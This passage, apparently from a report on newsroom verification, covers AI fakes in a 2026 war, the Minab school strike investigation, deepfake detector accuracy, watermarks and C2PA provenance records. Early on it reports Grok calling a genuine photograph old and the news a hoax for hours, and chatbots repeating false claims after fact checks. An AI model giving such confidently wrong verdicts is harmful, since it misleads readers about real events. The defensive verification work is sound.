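On 4 March, five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote that it "might have already broken the record" for viral AI-generated videos and images in a conflict. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* quotes him alongside examples from European broadcasters. One video showed a rocket destroying part of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which nobody had hit. Israel's prime minister posted a real video of himself with a generated voice speaking Farsi, which he doesn't speak. Iran's embassy in Austria published a generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Sardarizadeh was checking such material every day, but his remark was a tentative impression rather than a count.

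People also kept using the older trick of mislabeling real footage. A clip that supposedly showed a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh actually showed an earlier car accident.

Fake and altered satellite images were a newer problem. Krishna Karra of Bloomberg News told the Columbia Journalism Review that early in the war the Chinese company MizarVision published many images that turned out to be other companies' pictures, sharpened with AI or recoloured. In July, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let people make false satellite pictures, but quickly reversed the decision after journalists and others objected. If a Google Earth screenshot might be AI-generated, an editor has to check it by finding the same place in Google Earth.

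Genuine pictures also came under suspicion. Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, published a photograph of the damaged school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Social media users claimed that it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. When people asked Grok, its answers also described the picture as old and for hours called the news reports a hoax, relying on accounts that offered no evidence.

Early in a story, chatbots may make mistakes because they have little to draw on besides other people's posts. That can't be the only reason, because when Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, more than one gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published its checks. A reader who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real therefore risks being told that a fake is real or that a real picture is fake, and the answer sounds equally confident either way.

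### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school was the most serious test of newsrooms' methods in the war. Reports put the number of dead at 150 to 175, many of them children. Foreign reporters had to work largely from a distance, as at Al-Ahli, but this time they had daylight footage, satellite images and a building in a fixed location.

To confirm where the attack had happened, members of the European Broadcasting Union's verification network worked together to locate the school from satellite images, eyewitness videos and Farsi signs on two nearby buildings belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026), The Guardian found that only a wall built in recent years separated the school from the Guard's compound. NPR (2026) reported that the strikes had hit seven buildings in all, and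 described the compound as a former naval base. It found little activity in old satellite images of the airfield opposite, but could not confirm local officials' claim that the Guard had abandoned the base more than a decade earlier.

The next question was whether the school and the base were hit together. Malachy Browne of The New York Times told the Reuters Institute that videos of the two sites emerged within about 30 minutes of each other. After confirming the filming locations, he could place both sites in the same initial wave of attacks. This meant that whoever was bombing the base had most likely also hit the school next door.

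Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* later tested the timing with shadows. Unlike the BBC's team in the Cameroon case, investigators already knew the date, so a shadow's direction could give them the time. Applying the earlier formulas to Minab, at about 27 degrees north, gives these figures for 28 February:

| Time | Sun's altitude | Sun's bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours before solar noon | 44° | 136° |
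| One hour before solar noon | 52° | 155° |

The bearing changes by about 19 degrees in that hour, or about one degree every three minutes. An investigator who misjudges a shadow's direction by 5 degrees will therefore misjudge the time by about 15 minutes, and can still distinguish waves an hour apart but not ten minutes apart. Footage of a damaged building gives only the latest time the damage could have happened. If the shadows show that the footage was filmed before the second wave, the first wave must have hit the school. Bellingcat's analysis pointed to the first wave.

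### From the base to the school

On 8 March, Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency released a video of a missile striking the compound. Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to have in this war. AP matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in the video to satellite images, according to its report *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school*. BBC's *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows* suggests the missile probably hit a clinic about 200 metres from the school.

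Smoke was already rising near the school when the missile in the video arrived, so the video doesn't show the strike that killed the children. It does show that American missiles were hitting the same compound, and the case against the United States depends on combining that fact with the timing of the strikes.

Mehr also had an interest in blaming America, and, as with the Borhan Street video, there had been time to prepare a fake, in this case eight days. But Browne and Ismay (2026) wrote in The New York Times that Mehr's Minab video added to evidence from satellite images, social media posts and other verified videos, which had already indicated a precision strike on the school at the same time as the attacks on the base.

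Iran later photographed missile fragments that it said came from the scene. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* explains that The New York Times matched two parts to the portal's publicly archived pictures of Tomahawk remains found in Yemen. The match is good evidence of what the parts were but weaker evidence of where they landed, because Iran controlled the site and a Tomahawk had hit a building 200 metres away.

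Two US officials told Reuters in early March that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike, according to The Express Tribune's *New video footage links US missile to girls’ school strike in Iran*. The officials spoke anonymously and did not rule out new evidence, but their account was the most persuasive support because a military has little to gain from wrongly suspecting itself.

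The US government conceded much less in public. Trump blamed Iran, then said on 9 March, according to PolitiFact, that he was "willing to live with" whatever the investigation found. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the only side that targets civilians is Iran". A weapons expert quoted by Q Radio rejected the suggestion that the missile in the video was an Iranian Soumar. An Israeli government source told CBS News that Israel had not carried out the attack.

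Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July. In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased review. Officials told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Open-source work had pointed to the United States within ten days, but only insiders or internal records could show how the military chose the target.

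### Less to check against

In April, Planet Labs, an American satellite company, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Newsrooms can often use daily images to establish which day a building was damaged and whether a video's setting matches its supposed date. If the available images are weeks apart, several attacks may have happened between them.

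The supply of eyewitness video has also dropped. Alison Killing of the Financial Times says her team could collect a large amount of material on individual incidents in Syria and Ukraine, but found far less in Gaza and Iran. She thinks this is partly because people who want to commit abuses have realised how dangerous video can be to them. In the United Arab Emirates, which Iran struck in retaliation, influencers must follow strict rules on what they post, and some well-known Germans there said they had deleted material because they weren't sure what was allowed.

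Both losses make corroboration harder. In Minneapolis, a reporter who doubted one clip could check it against half a dozen others, but an editor with a single genuine clip from an Iranian town may have nothing to compare it with.

### What the work costs

Manisha Ganguly of The Guardian says she started open-source work with a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, but that it now requires very expensive software. Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, complains that The New York Times can afford the best satellite images but charities using the same techniques cannot, even though audiences compare their investigations directly.

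Verification also requires staff. The Wall Street Journal's visual investigations team had two members, and at least three colleagues joined them on the Saturday Pretti died. The Republic notes that few local newsrooms are equipped for the kind of forensic video studies the Star Tribune did of both shootings. Browne expects shrinking budgets to be a major problem for this kind of reporting, especially outside the largest organisations.

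Sharing verification work reduces some of this burden. European broadcasters located the Minab school together, and Bellingcat was the first to analyse the Mehr video, which the Associated Press and the BBC then examined. Because of the munitions archive, nobody had to find a second set of Tomahawk parts from scratch. EBU Spotlight's *Video verification at the heart of the U.S. ‘inflection point’* describes how members checked several Pretti clips and Spain's RTVE published a full breakdown that smaller broadcasters could consult.

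Newsrooms can safely share files, locations and reference pictures, because each newsroom can easily recheck them. Sharing conclusions is riskier, because when others repeat one newsroom's mistake, it can look like agreement, as it did over Al-Ahli. It would be sensible for one newsroom to do the slow search and for another, which has not seen the first one's conclusion, to repeat the step the story depends on.

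### Whether to debunk every fake

Full Fact published four fact checks involving suspected AI content in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked. These figures measure what one charity chose to check, so they don't show what share of the pictures people see is AI-generated.

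Much of this material may do little damage. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of false AI-generated or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026. It classed 94 as substantively false or misleading, but only 46 of the 112 (41%) as having substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to someone's health. The researchers used a model to assess potential harm and did not measure actual harm, and they say the sample was not exhaustive. If the same proportion applied to Full Fact's checks in October 2026, about one check in ten would concern an AI fake with substantive potential for harm.

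Imogen Piper, who works on visual forensics at The Washington Post, argues that investigators should not debunk every viral AI video. She is more concerned with how to prove that something is real. The Minneapolis cases support her view, because one well-established fact can refute many fakes. Once several verified videos showed Pretti holding a phone, Briceño could reject the picture of him with a gun before considering the missing head or the watermark. Similarly, the Belgian broadcaster VRT could answer a set of Dubai videos by establishing that nothing had hit the Burj Khalifa.

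Her approach has a drawback for people like Steven Grove, who could not wait for a full reconstruction while strangers were accusing him of a killing. A quick check is worthwhile when a fake contains a private person's name, a request for money or medical advice, or when someone is about to use it as evidence, as Durbin did. An organisation such as Full Fact can also justify checking more widely, since its main job is answering circulating claims. But a newsroom with five people available on a Saturday may need the afternoon to find the person who filmed the shooting from the other side of the street, and checking a cartoonish explosion in Dubai would use up that time.

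## Detection software in newsroom use

Software can score a clip in seconds, which appeals to a short-staffed newsroom, but its record on big stories is mixed. Detection tools gave The New York Times little help with Trump's picture of the captured Maduro, yet Google's watermark reader helped fact-checkers expose fakes of Maduro. A watermark reader looks for a signal that the generator's maker deliberately added, while most detectors look for unintended traces of the generator.

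### How a detector learns

To build a detector, developers collect many genuine and generated files and label each one. A neural network takes in a file and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means generated. The training program compares that number with the label, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the collection. The developers then set a threshold, usually 0.5, above which the tool classifies a file as generated.

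The network learns for itself which traces to use. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds: flaws within a single frame, inconsistencies between frames, statistical patterns in an image's fine detail, and physiological signs such as odd blinking. But a network may also learn something irrelevant. If the genuine pictures in a collection are more heavily compressed than the generated ones, it can score well just by recognising compression. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), such shortcuts distorted results on GenImage, a test set with millions of images from eight generators.

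A detection tool's score shows how closely a file resembles the fakes in the tool's training collection. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a score can't establish who made the file or whether its content is true. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of fakery only if the tool is calibrated, so that about 70% of the files with that score are fake. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) points out that users, including journalists, treat scores as degrees of trust, although most studies report only accuracy.

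Researchers also report a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. A tool with a high AUC can still misclassify many files if the threshold for labeling a file fake is set too high or too low.

### Why files from the internet are harder

New generators leave different traces from older ones. In results compiled by Jia and colleagues, a detector called FatFormer was right 98% of the time on an older test set but 77% of the time on GenImage. Another detector, SAFE, scored 88% on generators that were not in its training data, but only 59% when the subject matter changed.

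Re-digitising a picture, such as by photographing it on a screen, can make fakes even harder to detect. Several established methods caught between 0.1% and 46% of re-digitised fakes. This problem is common in news work. The specialists who doubted the Borhan Street video, for example, were looking at a recording of a monitor.

Ordinary compression can also make detectors less reliable. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, and compressing or enhancing the images could make the results significantly worse. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes an early demonstration in which testers lowered the resolution of a well-known Obama deepfake and cut its ending. A public tool then labelled it "not a deepfake".

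A single score for a whole image can hide a partial edit. For example, suppose a detector scores each patch of an image and averages the results, giving 0.9 to generated patches and 0.1 to real ones. An image with 5% of its area replaced would score only 0.14. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) found in *VendorBench-100* that small edits made with a phone's AI tools were the hardest fakes in their test to detect, largely for this reason.

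Detectors also mistake genuine files for fakes. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) found that most video detectors gave higher fake scores to real clips in which the speaker's mouth hardly moved, including 11 of 13 detectors on recordings of meetings. Footage of a witness listening to a question could therefore get a higher fake score than footage of one who is talking. Some tools have also mislabeled genuine footage of people who aren't white more often because they were trained largely on white faces.

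### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers long tested detectors mainly on fakes made in laboratories. Deepfake-Eval-2024 instead contains deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Poor tuning caused some of the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one open method's accuracy from 63% to 81%, close to the best commercial tool's 82%.

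*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, running the commercial tools in September 2025. Reality Defender was the most accurate on images, at 93.5%. About 86% of the images were fake, so labelling every image fake would have been about 86% accurate, and only four of the nine commercial tools did better. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, but four tools scored below 65%.

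The results were worse for video, where none of the three commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested beat the same crude rule. Hive classified about two-thirds of the fake videos as genuine.

In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 tools on 100 images chosen for their difficulty, 79 of them fake. Neural Defend did best, catching 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagging three of the 21 genuine images. Both image tests included products from some of the same companies, though the chatbot versions differed.

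| Company's product | Fakes caught, Lin and colleagues | Fakes caught, Deshmukh and colleagues | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged, Deshmukh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 94% | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| Hive | 82% | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Google's Gemini | 94% | 52% | 1 of 21 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 86% | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 82% | 23% | 2 of 21 |

The sharp drops don't show that the products got worse in a year, because most of the images in the later test were at most 256 pixels on the longer side. Fact-checkers or news organisations had already assessed the political images, so a chatbot that could search the web might have found their verdicts. A newsroom can't predict its own error rate from either test.

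The false-alarm figures are especially uncertain, because a tool that wrongly flags one genuine picture in ten would still have about an 11% chance of getting all 21 right.

Thresholds caused some of the misses. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, TruthScan had an AUC of 92% but caught only 35% of the fakes at its normal setting. A lower threshold would have caught more, but Lin and colleagues note that users rarely have enough files they know to be real or fake to choose a better one, and the best setting may change with each new generator.

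The most recent video tests, reported in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), paired 271 genuine clips of people speaking with 2,420 clips from newer generators. Nine academic detectors had AUCs of 44% to 70% on this set, compared with 76% to 94% on an older set of face swaps and talking faces. All nine were trained on a collection published in 2019, so the result mainly shows how detectors perform when nobody retrains them. The clips were silent and five seconds long, and the test did not include commercial detectors.

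Newer methods also performed poorly. In *WeVisForensics* (2026), two detectors published in 2025 averaged 49% and 57% accuracy across several sets of videos. One of them, ReStraV, caught only one in eight fakes from OpenAI's Sora 2.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose one in ten of the clips that reach a newsroom is fake, and the newsroom's detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips. Out of 1,000 clips, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 genuine clips. Of the 135 flagged clips, 90 are fake, so a flagged clip has about a 67% chance of being fake. Of the 865 clips the detector clears, 855 are genuine, so a cleared clip has about a 99% chance of being genuine.

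If better generators cut the catch rate to 50%, the detector flags 50 fakes and the same 45 genuine clips. A flagged clip then has about a 53% chance of being fake. A cleared clip has about a 94% chance of being genuine, only slightly higher than the 90% chance the editor knew it had before running any test.

| Share of clips that are fake | Share of fakes caught | Flagged clip is fake | Cleared clip is genuine | Genuine before any test |
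|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 67% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 53% | 94% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 91% | 66% | 50% |

The example assumes that the newsroom knows what share of its clips are fake, which it rarely does. Editors tend to test clips they already doubt, so the lower half of the table may be closer to their experience. The example also assumes that error rates measured elsewhere apply to the newsroom's own files, and that false alarms stay at 5% while the catch rate falls.

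Real false-alarm rates may well be higher. The rates published by Lin and colleagues imply that Reality Defender wrongly flagged about four of 32 genuine images. If that rate held where one image in ten was fake, only about 46% of flagged images would be fake, even though the tool caught 94% of fakes.

A determined forger with access to the detector a newsroom uses can also keep altering a clip until it passes. The tool could then catch almost no careful hoaxes, even if it does well on everything else.

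### The response force and the browser plugin

Some newsrooms send difficult files to specialists. WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts, and has since set up a regional version for Brazil's October 2026 election, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. The experts examine a submitted file, and WITNESS staff explain the findings and their limits in plain language.

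In a case from Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors, which gave conflicting results. One labeled the original as manipulated. The force's experts, who had better tools, then concluded that the deepfake was manipulated. In other cases, some experts declined to examine files because the quality was too low, which is more useful to an editor than an unfounded score.

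*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) sorts the force's past cases into "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" and "inconsistent", the last for files on which the experts could reach no conclusion. The "likely-authentic" label should be read with care, because it covers files in which the experts found no evidence of AI. When a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake, the experts judged it authentic but struggled to give evidence for that conclusion.

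WITNESS drew on such cases for *TRIED*, a checklist for judging detection tools (anlen and Wojciak, 2025). It has six criteria: a tool should handle real-world files, explain its results, be accessible to its intended users, work fairly across groups, stay up to date, and fit into a wider verification process. The checklist doesn't produce an error rate, so a buyer still needs to test the tool. But it covers problems that laboratory tests miss, such as a tool that requires programming skills or hasn't been updated for a year.

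For everyday checks, many journalists use a free browser plugin with more than 140,000 users. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the plugin's core components, an assistant from the University of Sheffield and AFP's Medialab. A user submits a link or file, and the assistant looks for matches among known fakes, checks whether fact-checkers have flagged the website, and recommends tools for the pictures and videos, including a detector for generated images, a metadata reader and a magnifier.

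In a survey, 72 people at a fact-checking conference rated their satisfaction with the assistant at an average of 3.56 out of 5. The score shows that they found it fairly useful, but it doesn't measure how accurate its detectors were. The plugin's main strength is that it combines the detector with several other checks, including a list of known fakes that can settle a case without the detector.

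Storyful's editor-in-chief, James Law, is more sceptical. In The Media Copilot's *Can you trust that clip?*, he argues that detectors are not reliable enough for newsroom use and do worse when there are no faces in the frame. Footage of explosions, like the Evin clip, often has none. His staff check the date, location and source, and insist on the raw file.

A newsroom choosing a detector shouldn't rely on a public test set alone. Roca and colleagues advise buyers not to compare commercial products using their own test set, because they can't stop developers from training on it. An editor could instead take unpublished photographs from the newsroom's archive, generate fakes from some of them, send everything through a messaging app and check which images the tool identifies correctly.

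### Where detectors help most

Detectors are most useful for deciding what to check first. In the base-rate example, a team that examines only the 135 flagged clips will find 90 of the 100 fakes without looking at the other 865. Even if the detector caught only 50% of the fakes, just over half of the flagged clips would be fake, compared with one in ten in the whole collection. This saves a lot of time, provided nobody treats the remaining clips as verified.

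Watermark checks can give much stronger evidence, but only when they find a watermark. Jia and colleagues report tests at a setting where at most one unmarked image in 1,000 would be wrongly read as watermarked. One robust method, VINE-R, still recovered its mark from 99.8% of images after an AI model regenerated them, but from only 36% after a generator turned them into video.

Suppose 30% of the fakes in the base-rate example carry a readable mark and 0.1% of genuine clips falsely test positive. A clip that tests positive is then about 97% likely to be fake. A negative result raises the chance that a clip is genuine only from 90% to about 93%, because most fakes also test negative.

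A watermark identifies the company whose generator produced or edited the file, but not who used the generator or how much they changed. An attacker can also forge it. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of one family of image generators in which a single marked picture could be enough to remove or imitate the mark. Someone could therefore try to discredit a genuine photograph by adding a watermark, so an editor still has to look for an earlier copy.

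Detectors also work better when the supposed speaker is well known, because some tools compare a recording with verified samples of that person's face or voice. WITNESS found that tools could be highly accurate on a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who appeared to speak straight to the camera with clear sound. The method is little use for people with few public recordings, as the response force found with a local journalist in Venezuela.

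### Acting on a score of 70%

Most of these advantages disappear when an editor has one clip, a deadline and an unexplained score of 70%. Even a calibrated score depends on the mix of files used for calibration. If half of those files were fake, a score of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. In a newsroom where one clip in ten is fake, the same score means odds of about 1 to 4, or a 21% chance that the clip is fake.

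Reporters can't make that adjustment if they don't know how the company calibrated the tool. Schellmann and colleagues write that journalists would be more comfortable with a yes or no. But a yes-or-no verdict on the same evidence would hide the uncertainty, and an editor could easily give it too much weight.

A detection tool would be more useful if it explained its result. If it marks the part of a picture it considers altered, a reporter can compare that part with another photograph. anlen and Wojciak recommend this kind of detail, along with warnings about file quality and gaps in the training data, but they accept that revealing too much about how a tool works can help forgers evade it. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests giving trusted partners only a limited number of checks, without confidence scores, because forgers can use small changes in a score to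 learn how to evade the detector.

Editors need to know how often a detection tool has been wrong on files like the one they are checking, not its exact score. An independent group could publish those error rates without revealing how the detector works. Schellmann and colleagues propose shared clearinghouses that would continually test tools for newsrooms. Until error rates exist for that kind of file, a score of 70% justifies looking for the original upload, but not publishing or rejecting the clip.

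### The calculator and the detective

Henk van Ess, an investigator and trainer who built ImageWhisperer, thinks detectors and human-style investigation each catch things the other misses. In PetaPixel's *This AI Image Detector Checks a Global Database of Debunked Pictures* (2026), he compares a detector to a health inspector who finds a rat in a chef's hat but deducts only a few points because the checklist doesn't ask about it. ImageWhisperer's *Why AI Detection Fails on the Fakes That Matter Most* calls the remedy "calculator plus detective".

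The tests support him about detectors, and they also show that people do badly when all they can do is look. Volunteers in the DF26 study caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76% of the genuine clips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people caught 72% of deepfakes but were just as confident about them as about real videos. Asking more people is only a partial solution. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) found that pooling judgments tended to catch more manipulation but could also produce more false alarms.

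However, investigators can also search for a picture's source and compare it with other evidence. A winter photograph of the gate exposed the Evin clip, and the BBC located the Cameroon killings from a ridge line and satellite images. Neither finding depended on a detector's score. So van Ess's claim is right about people who judge a picture by eye, but too strong for people who can use these methods.

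Part of the "detective" in his tool is another AI model, which looks for distorted faces or impossible shadows. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the best chatbot caught only 52% of the fakes, so a model of this kind can't replace a reporter. But ImageWhisperer's results are easier to check because it gives reasons in plain language and has a separate verdict for pictures that a person needs to examine.

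Agreement between the tool's detectors needs the same caution as agreement between newsrooms. In one example, the tool changes its verdict from "inconclusive" to "likely AI" because two of its three models return high-confidence results. If three detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine pictures, and their errors are independent, at least two will wrongly flag the same picture only 0.7% of the time. If heavy compression causes the same errors in all three, the rate could be close to 5%. A reporter who phones the photographer gets evidence that compression can't affect.

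## Signed provenance records inside a newsroom

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for documenting a picture from the moment someone takes it, whereas a detector looks for signs of fakery in a finished file. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes the coalition's members as mainly technology and news companies. A C2PA record, also called Content Credentials, is a signed account of a file's origin and edits. It resembles the audit trail that Reuters said it was developing with Adobe and Canon after the Hajj affair.

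### How a camera signs a photograph

The camera first calculates a hash, a number that depends on every part of the image. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera then writes statements called assertions. In C2PA's example, these include details of the camera, a thumbnail of the photograph and the hashes that tie the record to it. The camera lists the assertions and signs the list. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the whole package a manifest.

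Signing requires a pair of keys. The camera keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. One method the standard allows, RSA, is easiest to follow with very small numbers. Suppose the private key is 27, the public key is 3, both work with the number 55, and the hash is 8. The camera calculates:

signature = 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2

Here "mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55. To check the signature, a reader's software calculates 2³ mod 55 and gets 8, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the picture so that its hash was 9, the numbers would differ. Anyone could work out a private key this small, so real RSA keys are more than 600 digits long.

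The software must also identify the key's owner. A certificate links the public key to a company, usually the maker of the camera or editing program, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. An optional extension lets a photographer or publisher sign too. According to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), only products that meet the coalition's security requirements can get certificates on its official trust list.

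Even a legitimate crop changes the hash. Editing software that supports the standard therefore adds a new signed manifest, which lists the edits, gives the hash of the new version and refers to the earlier manifest. A reader's software can check the current hash, but it can't recalculate the original one from a cropped picture, so the reader has to trust that the editing program listed the changes correctly. A picture desk that kept the original can compare it with the edited version.

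### What a valid record proves

Jia and colleagues explain that a signature can show that nobody has changed the record since signing, but not that the scene is genuine. The table applies this to earlier cases, assuming everyone involved had used equipment and software that supported the standard.

| Case | What a complete record could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Walski's composite, 2003 | That he combined two frames | Nothing important |
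| Hajj's flares, 2006 | That somebody copied a flare | That the caption wrongly called the flares missiles |
| "Syrian hero boy", 2014 | That a camera recorded the scene | That the boy was an actor |
| The palace's Mother's Day picture, 2024 | Which edits somebody made | The state of the princess's health |
| Missile fragments from Minab, 2026 | That a camera photographed the fragments | Where the missile landed |

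A dishonest photographer can delete the manifest or use software that doesn't support it. Records would have exposed Hajj only if Reuters had required one with every picture and questioned any that arrived without it. A forger can also point a signing camera at a screen showing a generated picture, and the photograph will have a valid record. Some Sony cameras record depth information, which helps an editor recognise a flat screen.

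### How one newsroom kept losing the record

Schellmann and colleagues describe an unnamed news organisation that tried to preserve C2PA records from camera to reader. Schellmann and Kshirsagar, who place the organisation in North America, say one of its engineers reported problems at every step. The organisation relies on other companies' software to receive, edit, store and publish its pictures.

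The software that received photographs deleted their manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the supplier to fix it. Then the archive supplier moved to a cloud-based system, and the manifests seemed to have disappeared again. Staff had to investigate before they found that the manifests were intact. The publishing system still doesn't support C2PA, so it removes the manifest before publication. By July 2026, the organisation could check the records internally, but its readers could not.

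The trouble came from ordinary software, not an attack on the cryptography, and other newsrooms have found the same. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes a framework that more than 20 media organisations helped to develop. The paper found that older tools delete metadata when a file arrives, that converting a file to another format invalidates its hash, and that delivery networks send files to readers without their manifests. Most newsrooms can't yet maintain an unbroken chain of provenance records.

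Suppliers can fix these faults, but any later update may bring them back. A newsroom therefore needs to send a signed test picture through the whole system after each change and check that its record is still attached. Otherwise it may not notice the loss, because a picture that has had its record deleted by a program looks just like one that never had a record.

### Trials at Reuters, the BBC and other broadcasters

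Reuters tested signed photographs with Canon in 2023. Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* identifies edits that the agency permits as one of the main difficulties. Cropping a picture or correcting its exposure changes the file's hash just as a forgery would, so signing the file once in the camera isn't enough.

The BBC was also worried about impersonation. In April 2022, a fake report with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a station in Donbas. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told the broadcasting trade body IBC that the BBC could only "tweet denials". In September 2025, the BBC and Sony publicised a trial of signed news video. Advanced Television's *BBC R&D, Sony collaborate on C2PA compliant standards* (2025) reports Sony's claim that its PXW-Z300, launched that July, was the first camcorder to embed these signatures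 in video files. BBC R&D's *Content Credentials* (2025) says that fitting the technology into news production at scale is complex enough to hold back adoption.

A signing camera would not have exposed the 2022 fake, because the BBC hadn't filmed it. To expose fakes like that, a broadcaster has to sign what it publishes, so that people can notice when the signature is missing. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, which IPTC calls a world first for daily news. Viewers can inspect the signed files on a special page of its website. Someone who sees a doctored clip on social media would have to know about that page and go there to check it.

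Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, shows readers a "cr" mark that opens a window with the file's history. A certificate company supplied Suspilne's certificates for free. At a Tokyo meeting in October 2026, a Japanese broadcaster said it had been using C2PA in production for a year, according to IPTC (2026).

A video can carry a complete chain of signed records from camera to publisher. For a video about an industry meeting in Toronto in April 2026, a crew used a Sony camera that signs its footage and edited in Adobe Premiere, and CBC/Radio-Canada signed the result as publisher. Anyone can inspect the chain with IPTC's checking tool. But this was a showcase by some of the people who know the standard best, so it is weak evidence of how a small newsroom would manage on deadline.

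### Which cameras and phones sign pictures

Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photographs taken with their standard camera app since 2025. In September 2026, Apple announced a different system, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro (Apple, 2026). In an optional mode, the sensor signs its data and Apple's servers turn the data into a reference picture that users can't alter. Apple compares this picture to "a digital negative" (quoted in MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*, 2026).

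This could help a picture desk more than a list of edits would, because an editor can compare the two versions. But few bystanders are likely to switch on a special mode when something happens in front of them, and Apple did not offer the mode in China or the European Union at launch. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, based on a test version, reported that the system does not use C2PA. If the finished product does not use it either, picture desks will need separate ways to check iPhone pictures and C2PA files.

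### What platforms and publishers do with the records

By September 2024, TikTok had promised to label AI-generated uploads that carried Content Credentials, and Meta had joined the C2PA steering committee (Adobe, 2024). A year later, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms. According to the report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

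The news site Indicator checked 516 posts of AI-generated material in October 2025 and found labels on just over 30%. It ran a second audit in March 2026, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, in which a reporter posted more than 200 generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Platforms missed material partly because companies mark their output in different ways. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* found that Meta's generator used an older kind of metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read.

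A platform that reads a provenance record can also apply a misleading label. Meta tagged some photographers' real pictures "Made by AI" because the photographers had edited them in Photoshop, which adds Content Credentials automatically. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" after they complained, according to The Verge.

Both Indicator audits tested labels on generated material, so they don't measure how often a genuine news photograph keeps its record. The closest figures come from IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news websites. On 1 November 2026, it examined 7,350 images from 477 publishers and found a C2PA record in 0.54% of them, or about 40 pictures. Most of the others had probably never had one. But only 9.9% contained even the credits and captions that photographers and agencies have embedded in files for decades. News organisations can fairly complain that social media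 companies delete this information, but many also delete it on their own sites. IPTC's *About Metawatch* says that publishers remove some of it themselves and that their delivery networks remove more.

### Records that expose photographers and sources

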